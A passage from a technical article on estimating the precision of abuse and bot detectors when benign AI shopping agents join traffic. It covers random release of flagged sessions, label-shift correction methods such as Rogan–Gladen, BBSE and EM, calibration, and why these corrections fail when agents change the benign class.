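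Before the agents came, releasing the same 1% would have yielded only 140 cases a day, with a margin of error of almost eight percentage points. A site with a short queue therefore has to release a larger share or collect cases for longer to get a precise estimate.

The simple formula does not apply when release probabilities vary. Manapat recommended bootstrapping instead. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the records, with repeats allowed, recalculates precision, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error.

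Random release removes selection bias from the labels, but it doesn't make them complete. If only 10% of abuse were ever discovered, the invented site would identify nine of its 90 released abusive sessions and estimate its detector's precision at 1.2%.

### What the sample costs

Some of the released cases are real abuse. If each abusive session on the invented site cost $50, releasing 90 abusive sessions a day would cost $135,000 a month. Manapat suggested treating this loss as a budget that the risk team agrees to, and gave $10,000 a month as an illustration. That would cover 200 abusive sessions, or about 1,610 releases in total, which is one flag in 1,350. The monthly estimate of precision would still be within 1.6 points. Most operators can probably afford a monthly estimate, even if a daily one is too expensive.

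He also advised spending most of the budget close to the threshold, where the detector is least certain, and very little on the highest scores. Releasing too few high-scoring payments can make the estimates unstable. At a release rate of 1 in 10,000, each released payment has a weight of 10,000, and Stripe's first chart of precision over a rolling 90 days jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

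The release rate can also depend on the value at risk. A shop might release 2% of flagged orders under $100, 0.2% of those from $100 to $1,000, and none above $1,000. The weights correct for the different rates, but not for a rate of zero. The precision of flags above $1,000 could be anything from 0% to 100%, so if they make up a tenth of all flags, overall precision is uncertain by ten percentage points. A very low release rate for expensive orders is better than none if the shop can bear the occasional loss.

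When a site releases a blocked login that turns out to be abusive, the loss falls on a customer who never agreed to the risk. It would be safer to let the session in but still require proof of identity before any change to payment details or passwords. Abusers may also discover that the site releases some blocked attempts at random. If each attempt had its own 1% chance of release, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the site should make one random draw per card, account or device and keep the result for later attempts.

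When a released case will never produce an outcome, a reviewer has to judge it, so sampling takes staff time. Deng simulated this on a public dataset of online payments, using a system that could approve payments automatically only if random audits showed that few were fraudulent. When labels arrived three days late, auditing 5% of payments left 27.0% of all payments for people to review. Auditing 10% lowered that to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified more automatic approvals, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

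Evidence about fraud also becomes less reliable as it ages. On one day in the simulation, the system had 6,643 audited payments, 85 of them fraudulent, with an average age of 15 days. Deng's cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. Allowing for a possible rise of 0.007 percentage points a day since those audits would have put the estimate over the limit. The mix of agents can change within weeks, as it did when Muse appeared, so an estimate from 60-day-old disputes may not reflect the agents now visiting.

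### Appeals, challenges and reviewers

Many operators rely on labels that are easier to collect. The next table shows the precision they would estimate from each source for Case B, under invented assumptions about how people and agents respond. The true precision is 12.4%.

| Source of labels | Assumption | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 5% of wrongly blocked people appeal, as do the customers behind 0.5% of wrongly blocked agents; all other flags count as correct | 99.3% |
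| Solved challenges | People solve 95% of challenges; agents and abusers solve none | 95.5% |
| Reviewer verdicts | Reviewers judge people and abusers correctly but call half of the benign agents abusive | 53.8% |
| Random release of 1% | Every released case reveals its outcome | 12.4%, give or take 2.4 points |

Customers appeal only if they notice the block and think it worth complaining about. Someone whose agent reports that a shop was unavailable may buy elsewhere, and the agent itself usually has no way to appeal. Abusers can appeal too. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of how many customers the site has blocked, though a sudden rise is still a useful warning.

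A solved challenge is fairly good evidence that a visitor is human, although some abusers pay others to solve challenges for them. An unsolved challenge is poor evidence of abuse, because a benign agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA leaves the same record as a password-guessing script, and so does a person who gives up.

The accuracy of reviewers' verdicts depends on their evidence. The card investigators in the study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could phone the cardholder. A reviewer who sees only a data-centre address and a form filled in within milliseconds has the same evidence as the detector, and will tend to repeat its mistakes as well as make others. Teams also disagree about definitions. Senthil Nathan noted that a merchant may call a payment fraudulent even when it turns out not to be.

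Statistical estimates avoid the losses that releasing blocked traffic can cause. Tan and colleagues had a model rate each payment from 1 to 5 and blocked those rated 4 or 5. To judge which payments rated 4 could safely be released, they used the outcomes of allowed payments rated 3 that were at least two weeks old. This works if the two groups resemble each other. If most payments by benign agents are rated 4 and few are rated 3, the payments rated 3 contain too little evidence about those agents.

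Qu and colleagues used a newer model's scores to label payments that an older system had blocked. Adding these payments to the training data raised value-weighted precision by 4.7 points at 80% recall, compared with training on approved payments alone. But their test used chargebacks as labels, so it could not measure accuracy on the blocked payments. If both models are biased against agents, the new labels will repeat the older system's errors.

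### Separate error rates for people and agents

A single false positive rate for all benign traffic can stay constant while the detector gets worse for people. If the rate for people in Case B doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the detector would wrongly flag 3,450 more of them a day. If the agents' rate fell from 20% to 18.85% at the same time, the detector would produce 3,450 fewer false positives among agents, and the blended rate would stay at 6.41%.

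Estimating separate rates for agents and people takes larger samples. Of the 725 cases released each day, about 90 are abusive, 600 are benign agents and 35 are benign people. With 35 cases, the estimated rate for people could be from 0.33% to 0.67%. A week of releases narrows that range to between 0.44% and 0.56%. An operator who wants an answer sooner can release a larger share of the flagged sessions that look human and use the weights to correct for it.

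The operator also has to know which sessions are agents, and most agents don't identify themselves. If the site mistakes 5% of its benign agents for people, 15,000 sessions move into the human group, 3,000 of them wrongly flagged. The measured rate for people then rises from 0.5% to 0.91%, although nothing has changed for them. A practical solution is for the operator to report three groups: agents the site has identified, sessions with good evidence of a person, and everything else. The third group may be large, but it keeps the uncertain sessions out of the other two.

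Cloudflare found an error of this kind by breaking its results down by type of traffic. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* reports that the company's model had inaccurately scored visitors using HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's basic protocol, because its training data contained no such visitors. The next version of the model was more than 3.5 times as accurate on them. Cloudflare takes its labels from customer feedback, research on attacks and trusted hand-written rules. Those rules label only traffic whose origin is certain, so they probably leave out most agents that browse like people.

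### Comparing months at a fixed prevalence

Precision can change from month to month even if the detector stays the same. Qu and colleagues found that the precision of eBay's existing model, at 80% recall, fell from 61% in April 2026 to 19% in May, which they attributed to a change in the mix of fraud. In the European card data, precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards.

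A drop in prevalence can also lower a detector's precision. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports on a detector that averaged 95.5% precision on two datasets in which 100% and 82% of cases were positive. On a third dataset, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula for precision.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, remove this effect by calculating what precision would have been at a fixed reference prevalence, π₀:

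precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect flags, and π is the actual prevalence in that month. The operator can estimate all three from the weighted sample.

The formula, with a reference prevalence of 1%, distinguishes the two cases at the invented site. In Case A, agents added to the traffic, prevalence was 0.77%, and precision fell from 64.5% to 58.3%. This makes k 99/129, or 0.767, and the adjusted precision 9,000 / (9,000 + 0.767 × 6,450) = 64.5%, the same as before, so the detector had not become worse. In Case B, prevalence was already 1%, so the adjusted precision is still 12.4%, and the fall comes from the detector's treatment of agents.

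The reference value should be close to the real prevalence, as Siblini and colleagues advise. With a reference value of 50%, the site's precision would seem to fall only slightly, from 99.4% before the agents to 93.4% in Case B, even though the actual collapse in precision multiplied the queue by five.

### Drift alarms

Bot detectors need alarms that work without labels. DataDome's *How to monitor ML models without labels* explains that a vendor can't collect labels in real time, and that bots adapt quickly enough to change the model's inputs. The usual alarms track the distribution of scores and the share of traffic flagged. They can fire within hours but, as Deng's proof implies, they can't show whether errors have risen. An operator should treat them as a reason to release more blocked cases and measure the errors.

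These alarms should run on each group separately. If 10,000 agent sessions replace human ones and the detector flags 5% of them, the invented site's queue grows by only 3%, which could be mistaken for a busy day. But the flag rate within the agent group would be ten times the human rate from the first day.

Automatic thresholds can hide an increase in missed abuse. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) regularly resets its threshold based on recent scores to keep false alarms within a budget. If the invented site did this to hold its queue at 13,950 flags, an influx of high-scoring agents would push the threshold up. The queue would look normal, but more abusers would get through. An operator of such a system also needs an alarm on the threshold.

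The random sample needs an alarm too. At a 1% release rate, Case B should produce between about 670 and 780 releases a day. A count outside that range on several days suggests that the site isn't applying the probabilities it records, in which case every weight would be wrong. Alarms for weekly precision at the reference prevalence and for each group's false positive rate can be based on their margins of error. The limits have to be stricter when there are many groups, because 50 daily checks at the 95% level would produce two or three false alarms a day.

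Detector accuracy is worth checking separately during each software release. When Cloudflare updated its detector in stages, accuracy dropped on home broadband networks, where it expected most visitors to be people. The drop followed the update from one batch of data centres to the next, so engineers reversed the update before it reached most of them. Home broadband is now a less reliable reference group, because agents that run on customers' own computers use it too. Long-standing customers who order through the shop's own mobile app may be a better group for now.

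## Estimating a changed share of abuse and correcting scores

Labels arrive late, but a detector scores today's traffic at once. If only the share of abuse has changed since the team last had good labels, the scores are enough to estimate the new share, and the team can then correct each score without retraining the model. Case A, in which 300,000 agent sessions join the existing traffic and the detector treats them just as it treats people, shows both steps:

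1. Estimate the new prevalence. The detector flags 15,450 of 1,300,000 sessions, or 1.19%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, that implies a prevalence of 0.77%, which is correct.
2. Correct each score. Before any evidence, the odds of abuse used to be 1 to 99 and are now 1 to 129, which is 0.767 times as high. A session scored 50% has odds of 1. Its corrected odds are 0.767, a probability of 43%.

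### The label-shift assumption

Both steps depend on an assumption called label shift. Let y be a session's true class, abusive or benign, and let x be everything the detector observes about it. Under label shift, p(y), the share of sessions in each class, changes, while p(x | y), the distribution of observations within each class, stays the same.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, explain the idea with a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model is trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in January it detects pneumonia in 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, so p(x | y) has not changed, but the disease has become more common. Because pneumonia was rare in the training data, the model will tend to classify unclear cases as healthy, so the true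 figure may be above 5%.

The label shift assumption suits problems in which the class causes the observations, as a disease causes symptoms. Abuse arguably fits this pattern, because the intent to test stolen cards shapes how someone behaves. The main alternative is covariate shift, in which the mix of observations changes but p(y | x), the chance that a given observation means abuse, does not. The old scores then need no correction. Unlabelled traffic alone is often not enough to tell which assumption holds. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that different assumptions can fit the same data and call for different actions.

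Case A satisfies label shift because its invented agents look to the detector exactly like people. Real agents often don't.

### Why one multiplication corrects a score

A score's odds are the prior odds of abuse multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the session. Label shift leaves the evidence as strong as before, so the correction only has to replace the old prior odds with the new ones:

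corrected odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

In Case A, a score of 90% becomes 87% and a score of 10% becomes 7.9%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the general method for more than two classes. It multiplies the score for each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the scores add up to 100%.

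The same formula corrects scores from a model trained on an artificial mix of abusive and benign cases. Saerens and colleagues use the example of a medical study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Fraud teams often do something similar because real data contain so few abusive cases. If half the training cases were abusive and the true prevalence is 1%, a score of 50% should be corrected to 1%, and a score of 99% to 50%.

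### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists met the first step of this problem long ago, because the share of people who test positive is not the share who have the disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that it is a bad estimate and gave the adjustment. Let F be the share of sessions that the detector flags. The formula for the number of flags, divided by the number of sessions, gives F = πr + (1 − π)f, where r is recall and f the false positive rate. Solving it for prevalence gives

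π = (F − f) / (r − f)

In Case A, the estimated share of abuse is (1.19% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.77%. Precision equals πr/F, so it can be calculated without new labels. The result is 58.3%, which matches the true precision.

The estimator works only if recall differs from the false positive rate. If a detector flags abusive and benign sessions equally often, its overall flag rate doesn't depend on the share of abuse. Both rates must also be correct for today's traffic. This is a weaker requirement than label shift, because scores can change within each class as long as the same share stays above the threshold. Correcting individual scores, however, requires the whole score distribution within each class to be unchanged.

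If a team believes that its false positive rate is 1.5% but the detector flags only 1.19% of sessions, the estimated share of abuse is negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that no prevalence could have produced such data at the assumed error rates. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. An operator should keep the negative number in the log, because replacing it hides a warning that the assumed rates are wrong and makes the average of many daily estimates too high.

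### Small errors at low prevalence

Even if label shift holds exactly, the team has to estimate recall and the false positive rate from a limited number of labelled cases, which can make the corrected share very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey of HIV among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women who took a rapid test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and had given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%.

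About four-fifths of that variance comes from the 32 uninfected women. The estimate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and −1.0% if two had.

With m labelled abusive cases, b labelled benign cases and n unlabelled ones, Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance is

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + π²r(1 − r)/m + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/b] / (r − f)²

When abuse is rare, π² is tiny and the middle term is close to zero, so uncertainty about recall hardly matters. The next table applies the formula to Case A with one day's traffic and 1,000 labelled abusive sessions.

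| Labelled benign sessions | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77%, give or take 0.49 points |
| 10,000 | 0.77%, give or take 0.16 points |
| 100,000 | 0.77%, give or take 0.06 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.77%, give or take 0.03 points |

With 1,000 labelled benign sessions, the team can't tell whether abuse has risen or fallen from 1%. With 10,000, it can tell that abuse has fallen, but the corrected value of a 50% score could be anywhere from 38% to 48%. By the same formula, a team with a fixed labelling budget does best with about 30 benign cases for each abusive one. Most teams instead collect mainly abusive cases.

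A systematic error in the false positive rate is worse than a random one because more traffic doesn't reduce it. If the team puts the rate at 0.5% and it has always been 0.6%, the estimated prevalence is about 0.11 percentage points too high, whatever the true prevalence. That overstates abuse by a seventh on the invented site, and it would more than double the estimate in a payment system where 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent.

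Early COVID-19 antibody surveys faced this difficulty because few people in most places had been infected. Suppose 1.5% of a sample tests positive and the test detects 80% of past infections. If the test wrongly gives a positive result to 0.5% of uninfected people, about 1.3% of the population has been infected. If that error rate is 1.5%, the survey is compatible with no past infections. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) objected in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that researchers often apply the Rogan–Gladen formula as if they knew the test's error rates exactly. Using a large Spanish survey as an example, they argued that allowing for this uncertainty changes the interpretation of such surveys.

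Standard confidence intervals often leave out uncertainty in the error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four methods for the interval around a Rogan–Gladen estimate, and three of them treat the error rates as known. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own interval, performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Edwards and colleagues suggest a bootstrap that resamples both the survey and the labelled cases. A fraud team can do this with the records from its random pass-through.

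### Black Box Shift Estimation

Operators often want the share of each kind of abuse, such as card testing, credential stuffing and scraping, as well as the total. Lipton and colleagues introduced Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which extends the Rogan–Gladen idea to any number of classes.

The method starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector assigns each class to cases of each true class. Let C be that matrix, measured on labelled data and expressed as shares of all cases, and let μ be the shares of today's unlabelled traffic that the detector assigns to each class. The unknown is w, the ratio of each class's new share to its old share. Under label shift, μ = Cw, so

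w = C⁻¹μ

With two classes this amounts to two equations. In the invented site's labelled data, 0.9% of sessions are abusive and flagged, 0.495% benign and flagged, 0.1% abusive and not flagged, and 98.505% benign and not flagged. In Case A the detector flags 1.19% of sessions, so

0.9% × w_abusive + 0.495% × w_benign = 1.19%

0.1% × w_abusive + 98.505% × w_benign = 98.81%

The solution is 0.769 for abuse and 1.002 for benign traffic. Multiplying the old 1% prevalence by 0.769 gives 0.77%, the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

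Lipton and colleagues list three conditions:

- Label shift holds.
- Every class in today's traffic also occurs in the labelled data. A new kind of abuse therefore breaks the method.
- The confusion matrix has an inverse, which for two classes means that recall differs from the false positive rate.

The method is called "black box" because it needs only the detector's outputs. The detector can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the labelled data show how it errs. A site can therefore apply the method to a detector whose vendor won't disclose how it works. If the detector can't separate two kinds of abuse, the operator can merge them and estimate their combined share. If a class is so rare that the detector never chooses it, the operator can use the average score for that class instead of the count.

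Rare classes still make the estimates unstable. Lipton and colleagues' error bound grows as the matrix's smallest singular value shrinks. Even for a perfect classifier, that value is only the share of the rarest class, which would be 0.01 on the invented site and 0.5 if half the labelled data were abusive. They therefore recommend labelling equal numbers from each class when nothing is known about future shares. An operator who knows that abuse will stay rare should still prefer the benign-heavy mix that follows from the variance formula.

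Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, also warns that inverting the matrix can turn small random fluctuations into large errors. Kimura's version gives a range for each share and uses information from similar classes to help estimate the shares of rare ones. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) produces ranges too, by treating each entry of the matrix as a count from a random sample and finding which weights are consistent with all the counts.

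### Testing whether the shares have changed

Under the same three conditions, the distribution of the detector's outputs changes if and only if the class shares change. An operator can therefore detect a change in the shares by comparing old and new scores with a standard two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues found that this worked better than comparing the images, and almost as well as comparing the true labels.

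They recommend correcting the model only after such a test finds a change, because an unnecessary correction adds noise. But on a large site, the test will nearly always find a change. With 1 million sessions before and 1.3 million after, a difference of 0.03 percentage points in the share flagged is statistically significant, so the size of the estimated change is a better basis for the decision than its significance.

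The test also reacts to changes other than label shift, so a difference in outputs may only mean that the benign class looks different from before. An alarm on the detector's overall error rate has a similar weakness. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that this rate changes with the class shares whenever the detector's error rates differ between classes. On the invented site, the detector misclassifies 0.595% of sessions before the agents arrive and 0.573% in Case A, although its recall and false positive rate are unchanged.

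### Expectation-maximisation

Rogan and Gladen's formula uses only whether the detector flagged a session, so a score just above the threshold counts the same as a score of 99%. Saerens and colleagues developed a method that uses the scores themselves. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation, or EM, a general technique for estimating hidden quantities by repeated approximation:

1. Start with the old prevalence.
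2. Correct every score in today's traffic for the current estimate of prevalence, using the odds formula.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the invented site's detector gives only two scores. Flagged sessions score 64.5%, the detector's original precision, and all others score 0.1%, the share of them that were abusive. In Case A the scores average 0.87%, which is below the old prevalence of 1% but still too high, because the scores are based on the old prevalence. Correcting them for a prevalence of 0.87% lowers the flagged sessions' score to 61.2% and the average to 0.81%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 0.79%, 0.78% and 0.77% in the next three rounds.

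In this example EM gives the same answer as Rogan and Gladen's formula because a score with only two possible values is no more informative than a flag. EM can do better when scores cover a full range. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers from two artificial classes and tested it on samples of 1,000 cases with different shares of each class. When the first class made up 10% of the sample, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true shares would have raised it to 94.0%.

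Both methods greatly overestimated the share of the rare class, though, and 10% is a far larger share than abuse has on most sites. The paper also proposes a test for whether the shares have changed, which compares how well the old and new shares explain the scores. In the experiment, it detected every change and gave no false alarms when the shares were equal.

EM finds the shares that make today's scores most probable, so later researchers call it a maximum-likelihood method. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at a local optimum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) that this cannot happen, because the likelihood has no separate local peaks.

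### Calibrating the scores first

EM uses scores as probabilities, so they have to be calibrated. In a calibrated detector, for example, about 30% of sessions scored 30% are abusive. Most detectors are not calibrated at first. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a rule system's points are not probabilities.

An example from Garg and colleagues shows the effect of poor calibration. Two classes are equally common in the labelled data, and a classifier gives every case one of two scores. If it always assigns a 95% probability to its predicted class but is right only 84% of the time, and the share of one class then drops from 50% to 10%, their formula implies that maximum likelihood will estimate the new share at 20%. The error is proportional to the size of the shift, so it is zero while the classes remain equally common. A team that checks its estimator only in a period without change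 could therefore miss the problem.

For a detector with two classes, the usual remedy is Platt scaling. The team takes labelled cases that it did not use for training and fits two numbers, A and B:

log of calibrated odds = A × (log of raw odds) + B

A raises or lowers the detector's confidence, and B shifts all the scores up or down. Temperature scaling, a popular simpler method, has no B. Alexandari and colleagues found that omitting B produced systematic bias, meaning that the average score no longer matched the true share of each class. They recommend adding a B for each class, which they call bias-corrected temperature scaling. With two classes, this is the same as Platt scaling.

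The labelled cases must represent all traffic, so a weighted random pass-through sample is a better source than reviewed flags alone.

Researchers disagree slightly over which figure to use for the old prevalence. Alexandari and colleagues use the average calibrated score on the labelled data instead of the true share of abusive cases, and prove that EM then estimates no change when nothing has changed. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, got better results with the true share, especially when scores were poorly calibrated. An operator can test both on a past period whose prevalence is now known.

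### How the methods compare

Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and diseased retinas. The confusion-matrix methods usually beat EM without calibration, but EM was usually the best with bias-corrected calibration. On one set of object images, with a large shift and 8,000 cases, EM's squared error was about nine times that of the best confusion-matrix method without calibration and about a quarter of it with calibration.

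Garg and colleagues found that calibrated maximum likelihood had between a half and a tenth of the squared error of BBSE, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they ran maximum likelihood on the confusion matrix instead of the full scores. BBSE is therefore less accurate because it discards information by sorting scores into a few classes, and the way it solves the equations makes little difference. Maximum likelihood was also more accurate in a simulation where one class, much like abuse, made up only 1% of the new data. But that simulation used the true probabilities, so calibration was perfect.

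LEIP, a newer competing method from Zhang and colleagues, works in three stages. It first accepts the most confident predictions as correct and counts how many fall into each class. It then takes the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each score for the class shares counted so far, and adds the predicted class to the count. Finally, it corrects all the scores with the resulting shares and counts again. The table shows the squared error, in thousandths, on object images, with a large shift and 2,500 labelled cases.

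| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted classes | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Confusion matrix (a stabilised form of BBSE) | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

On handwritten digits, LEIP was slightly worse than EM with no calibration or temperature scaling, and better with the bias-corrected kind.

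LEIP looks risky for abuse detection. By default, it first accepts the most confident cases, in a share equal to the lowest recall of any class, which is 90% of sessions on the invented site. Nearly all of these sessions are benign, and they might include none that the detector classifies as abusive. LEIP would then estimate the share of abuse as zero, and the formula would multiply every later abuse score by zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different cut-off for classifiers that are very inaccurate on some classes, but they tested ten classes that were equally common in the training data.

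None of these comparisons used abuse data or classes as unequal as abusive and benign traffic. For a detector with few labels or an unreliable probability scale, the Rogan–Gladen formula is the safer choice because it uses only rates the team has measured. A well-calibrated detector can benefit from EM. If the two methods give very different answers on the same day, the team should check the calibration and the label-shift assumption before correcting any scores.

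Better estimates of prevalence don't always lead to better decisions. Alexandari and colleagues reported that correcting scores raised accuracy on object images by nearly six percentage points when the shift was large and by less than one when it was small. Zhang and colleagues saw only a slight increase for large shifts and no significant difference for smaller ones. With large shifts, the correction also substantially lowered recall averaged over all classes. When a class becomes rare, the corrected model assigns fewer cases to it, which removes false positives and some true positives. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current ways of adapting classifiers don't consistently help.

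### When prevalence moves every day

Abuse comes in waves, so an estimate from last month may be out of date. The simplest remedy is to repeat the calculation for a recent window of traffic. Epidemiologists do this with weekly test results, as in *From case counts to probability sampling*. That paper notes that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is reliable in large samples if the test's error rates stay constant.

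Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window reduces random error but relies on older data. In Case A, random variation in the number of flags adds about 0.10 percentage points of uncertainty to an estimate from one hour of traffic, 0.02 points for a day and less than 0.01 for a week. A daily window is therefore long enough for a site of this size, but a site with 10,000 sessions a day would need months to reach the same margin.

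Estimated changes in prevalence between days are more reliable than the estimate for any one day. An error in the false positive rate shifts every day's estimate by nearly the same amount, so it almost cancels when the operator subtracts one estimate from another. If the invented site's false positive rate were actually 0.6% instead of 0.5%, its estimated prevalence would be wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the estimated 0.23-point fall in abuse would still be correct.

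Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, went further and updated the model itself as the shares changed over time, which they call online label shift. In each round, their method uses BBSE to estimate the current shares from a small batch of unlabelled cases, reweights the old labelled data to match, and adjusts the model slightly. Because nobody knows in advance how fast the shares will change, it runs several copies of the model that learn at different speeds and combines them.

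They measure success against an ideal model with the right answer for each round. After T rounds, the total shortfall grows no faster than V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the total movement in the class shares. The average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero if the shares eventually settle, but not if they keep moving by the same amount every day. A second version of the method reuses past rounds when the shares follow a pattern, as abuse might on weekends or paydays.

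*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) argues that existing online methods for streaming data, like the older offline ones, don't account for training data in which some classes are much larger than others. Fraud data are an extreme case of this imbalance. For a two-class detector, correcting the scores once a day with the odds formula is also much easier to audit than a model that changes every round.

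### The ranking stays the same

With two classes, the correction multiplies every session's odds of abuse by the same number, so the scores change but their order doesn't. If reviewers check the 10,000 highest-scoring sessions each day, they will see the same sessions after the correction, in the same order and with the same share of real abuse. Measures of ranking such as AUC don't change either.

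The correction matters only when someone uses the score as a probability, for example to block every session that is more likely than not to be abusive. In Case A, applying a 50% threshold to the corrected scores has the same effect as applying a 56.6% threshold to the original scores, so an operator can change the threshold instead of correcting the scores.

When there are several kinds of abuse, correcting the scores can change the ranking because each kind has its own multiplier. Suppose one session has a 40% chance of being card testing, another has a 45% chance of being scraping, and each is otherwise benign. If the odds of scraping have halved and the odds of card testing haven't changed, the scraping score falls to 29%, and the card-testing session now ranks above the scraping session.

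## When label-shift correction gives the wrong answer

The corrections in the previous section work only if the distribution of detector scores within each class stays the same. Benign agents usually change that distribution for the benign class. In Case B, 300,000 agent sessions replace human ones, and the detector flags 20% of the agent sessions. The prevalence of abuse stays at 1%, but the share of benign sessions flagged rises from 0.5% to 6.41%, which violates the label-shift assumption.

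A team that doesn't know this sees 72,450 flags in 1,000,000 sessions, or 7.245%. Using its old error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula, it estimates prevalence as (7.245% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 7.5%, when the true figure is 1%.

If the team then corrects its scores, the correction multiplies each session's estimated odds of abuse by about 8. A session that scored 10% now scores 47%, and a rule that blocks sessions scoring above 50% now blocks every session that used to score above 11%. Agents with middling scores are the most likely to be affected. If the correction raised the share of agents flagged from 20% to 40%, the site would wrongly flag another 60,000 agent sessions a day.

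The correction moves the scores in the wrong direction. Before the agents came, 64.5% of flagged sessions were abusive, and now 12.4% are. The correction puts the current share at 93.6%, so a dashboard that used it to estimate precision would show a large improvement when precision had fallen sharply.

Every 10,000 human sessions that agents replace add about 0.22 percentage points to the estimate, so replacing 46,000, less than 5% of traffic, is enough to double it.

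More elaborate estimators also assume label shift. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gives the same 7.5% when the detector has only two scores, and Zhang and colleagues assume label shift for their newer method, LEIP. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats pure label shift as a boundary case, in which error guarantees measured for each class on old data still hold without new labels. In Case B, the guarantee still holds for recall, which remains 90%, but not for the false positive rate.

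### Agents as a third class

An operator can try to restore the label-shift assumption by splitting the benign class into people and agents. This requires a detector with at least three outputs. Suppose the invented site adds a "looks automated" output to "flag" and "pass", and has labelled examples of all three classes. The table shows how often each class gets each output, and the totals for Case B.

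| Output | Abuse | People | Agents | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90% | 0.5% | 20% | 7.245% |
| Looks automated | 8% | 0.5% | 70% | 21.425% |
| Pass | 2% | 99% | 10% | 71.33% |

Each row gives one equation. For flags it is

90% × abuse + 0.5% × people + 20% × agents = 7.245%

Solving the three equations together gives 1% abuse, 69% people and 30% agents, which is the true mix. With that mix, the calculated chance that a flagged session is abusive is 12.4%, which is also correct.

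The team could not have solved for the shares of three classes with only "flag" and "pass" outputs. A flag share of 7.245% fits 1% abuse and 30% agents, but also 7.5% abuse and no agents, or no abuse and 34.6% agents.

Because agents produce most of the flags, a two-point error in their assumed shares can almost double the corrected estimate of abuse or reduce it nearly to zero. If the team wrongly believes that the agents' shares are 18%, 72% and 10%, it estimates abuse at 1.85%. If it believes they are 22%, 68% and 10%, it estimates 0.09%.

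Labelling more agent sessions reduces the random part of this error, but slowly. Even if the team knew the other two columns exactly, an estimate of 1% abuse would have a margin of 1.1 points with 1,000 labelled agent sessions, 0.34 points with 10,000, and 0.2 points with 29,000. If the team can let some flagged sessions through, releasing 725 at random and labelling them gives about the same margin as the 29,000, provided recall is still 90%. At a 1% release rate, that takes one day.

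The agents' column can also go out of date. Suppose two agents each supply half of the agent traffic, and the detector flags 10% of one and 30% of the other, for an average of 20%. If the first grows to 60% of agent traffic, the average falls to 18%. Assuming the lost flags became "looks automated" results, a team still using 20% would estimate abuse at 0.12%. Real shifts can be much larger, as Comet's decline during 2026 showed.

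### Hidden subgroups

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this kind of change local covariate shift. They give the example of ecologists who estimate amounts of plankton from photographs and group species into broader classes. When one species blooms, its class becomes more common and looks different. If the ecologists had counted each species separately, they would have seen ordinary label shift.

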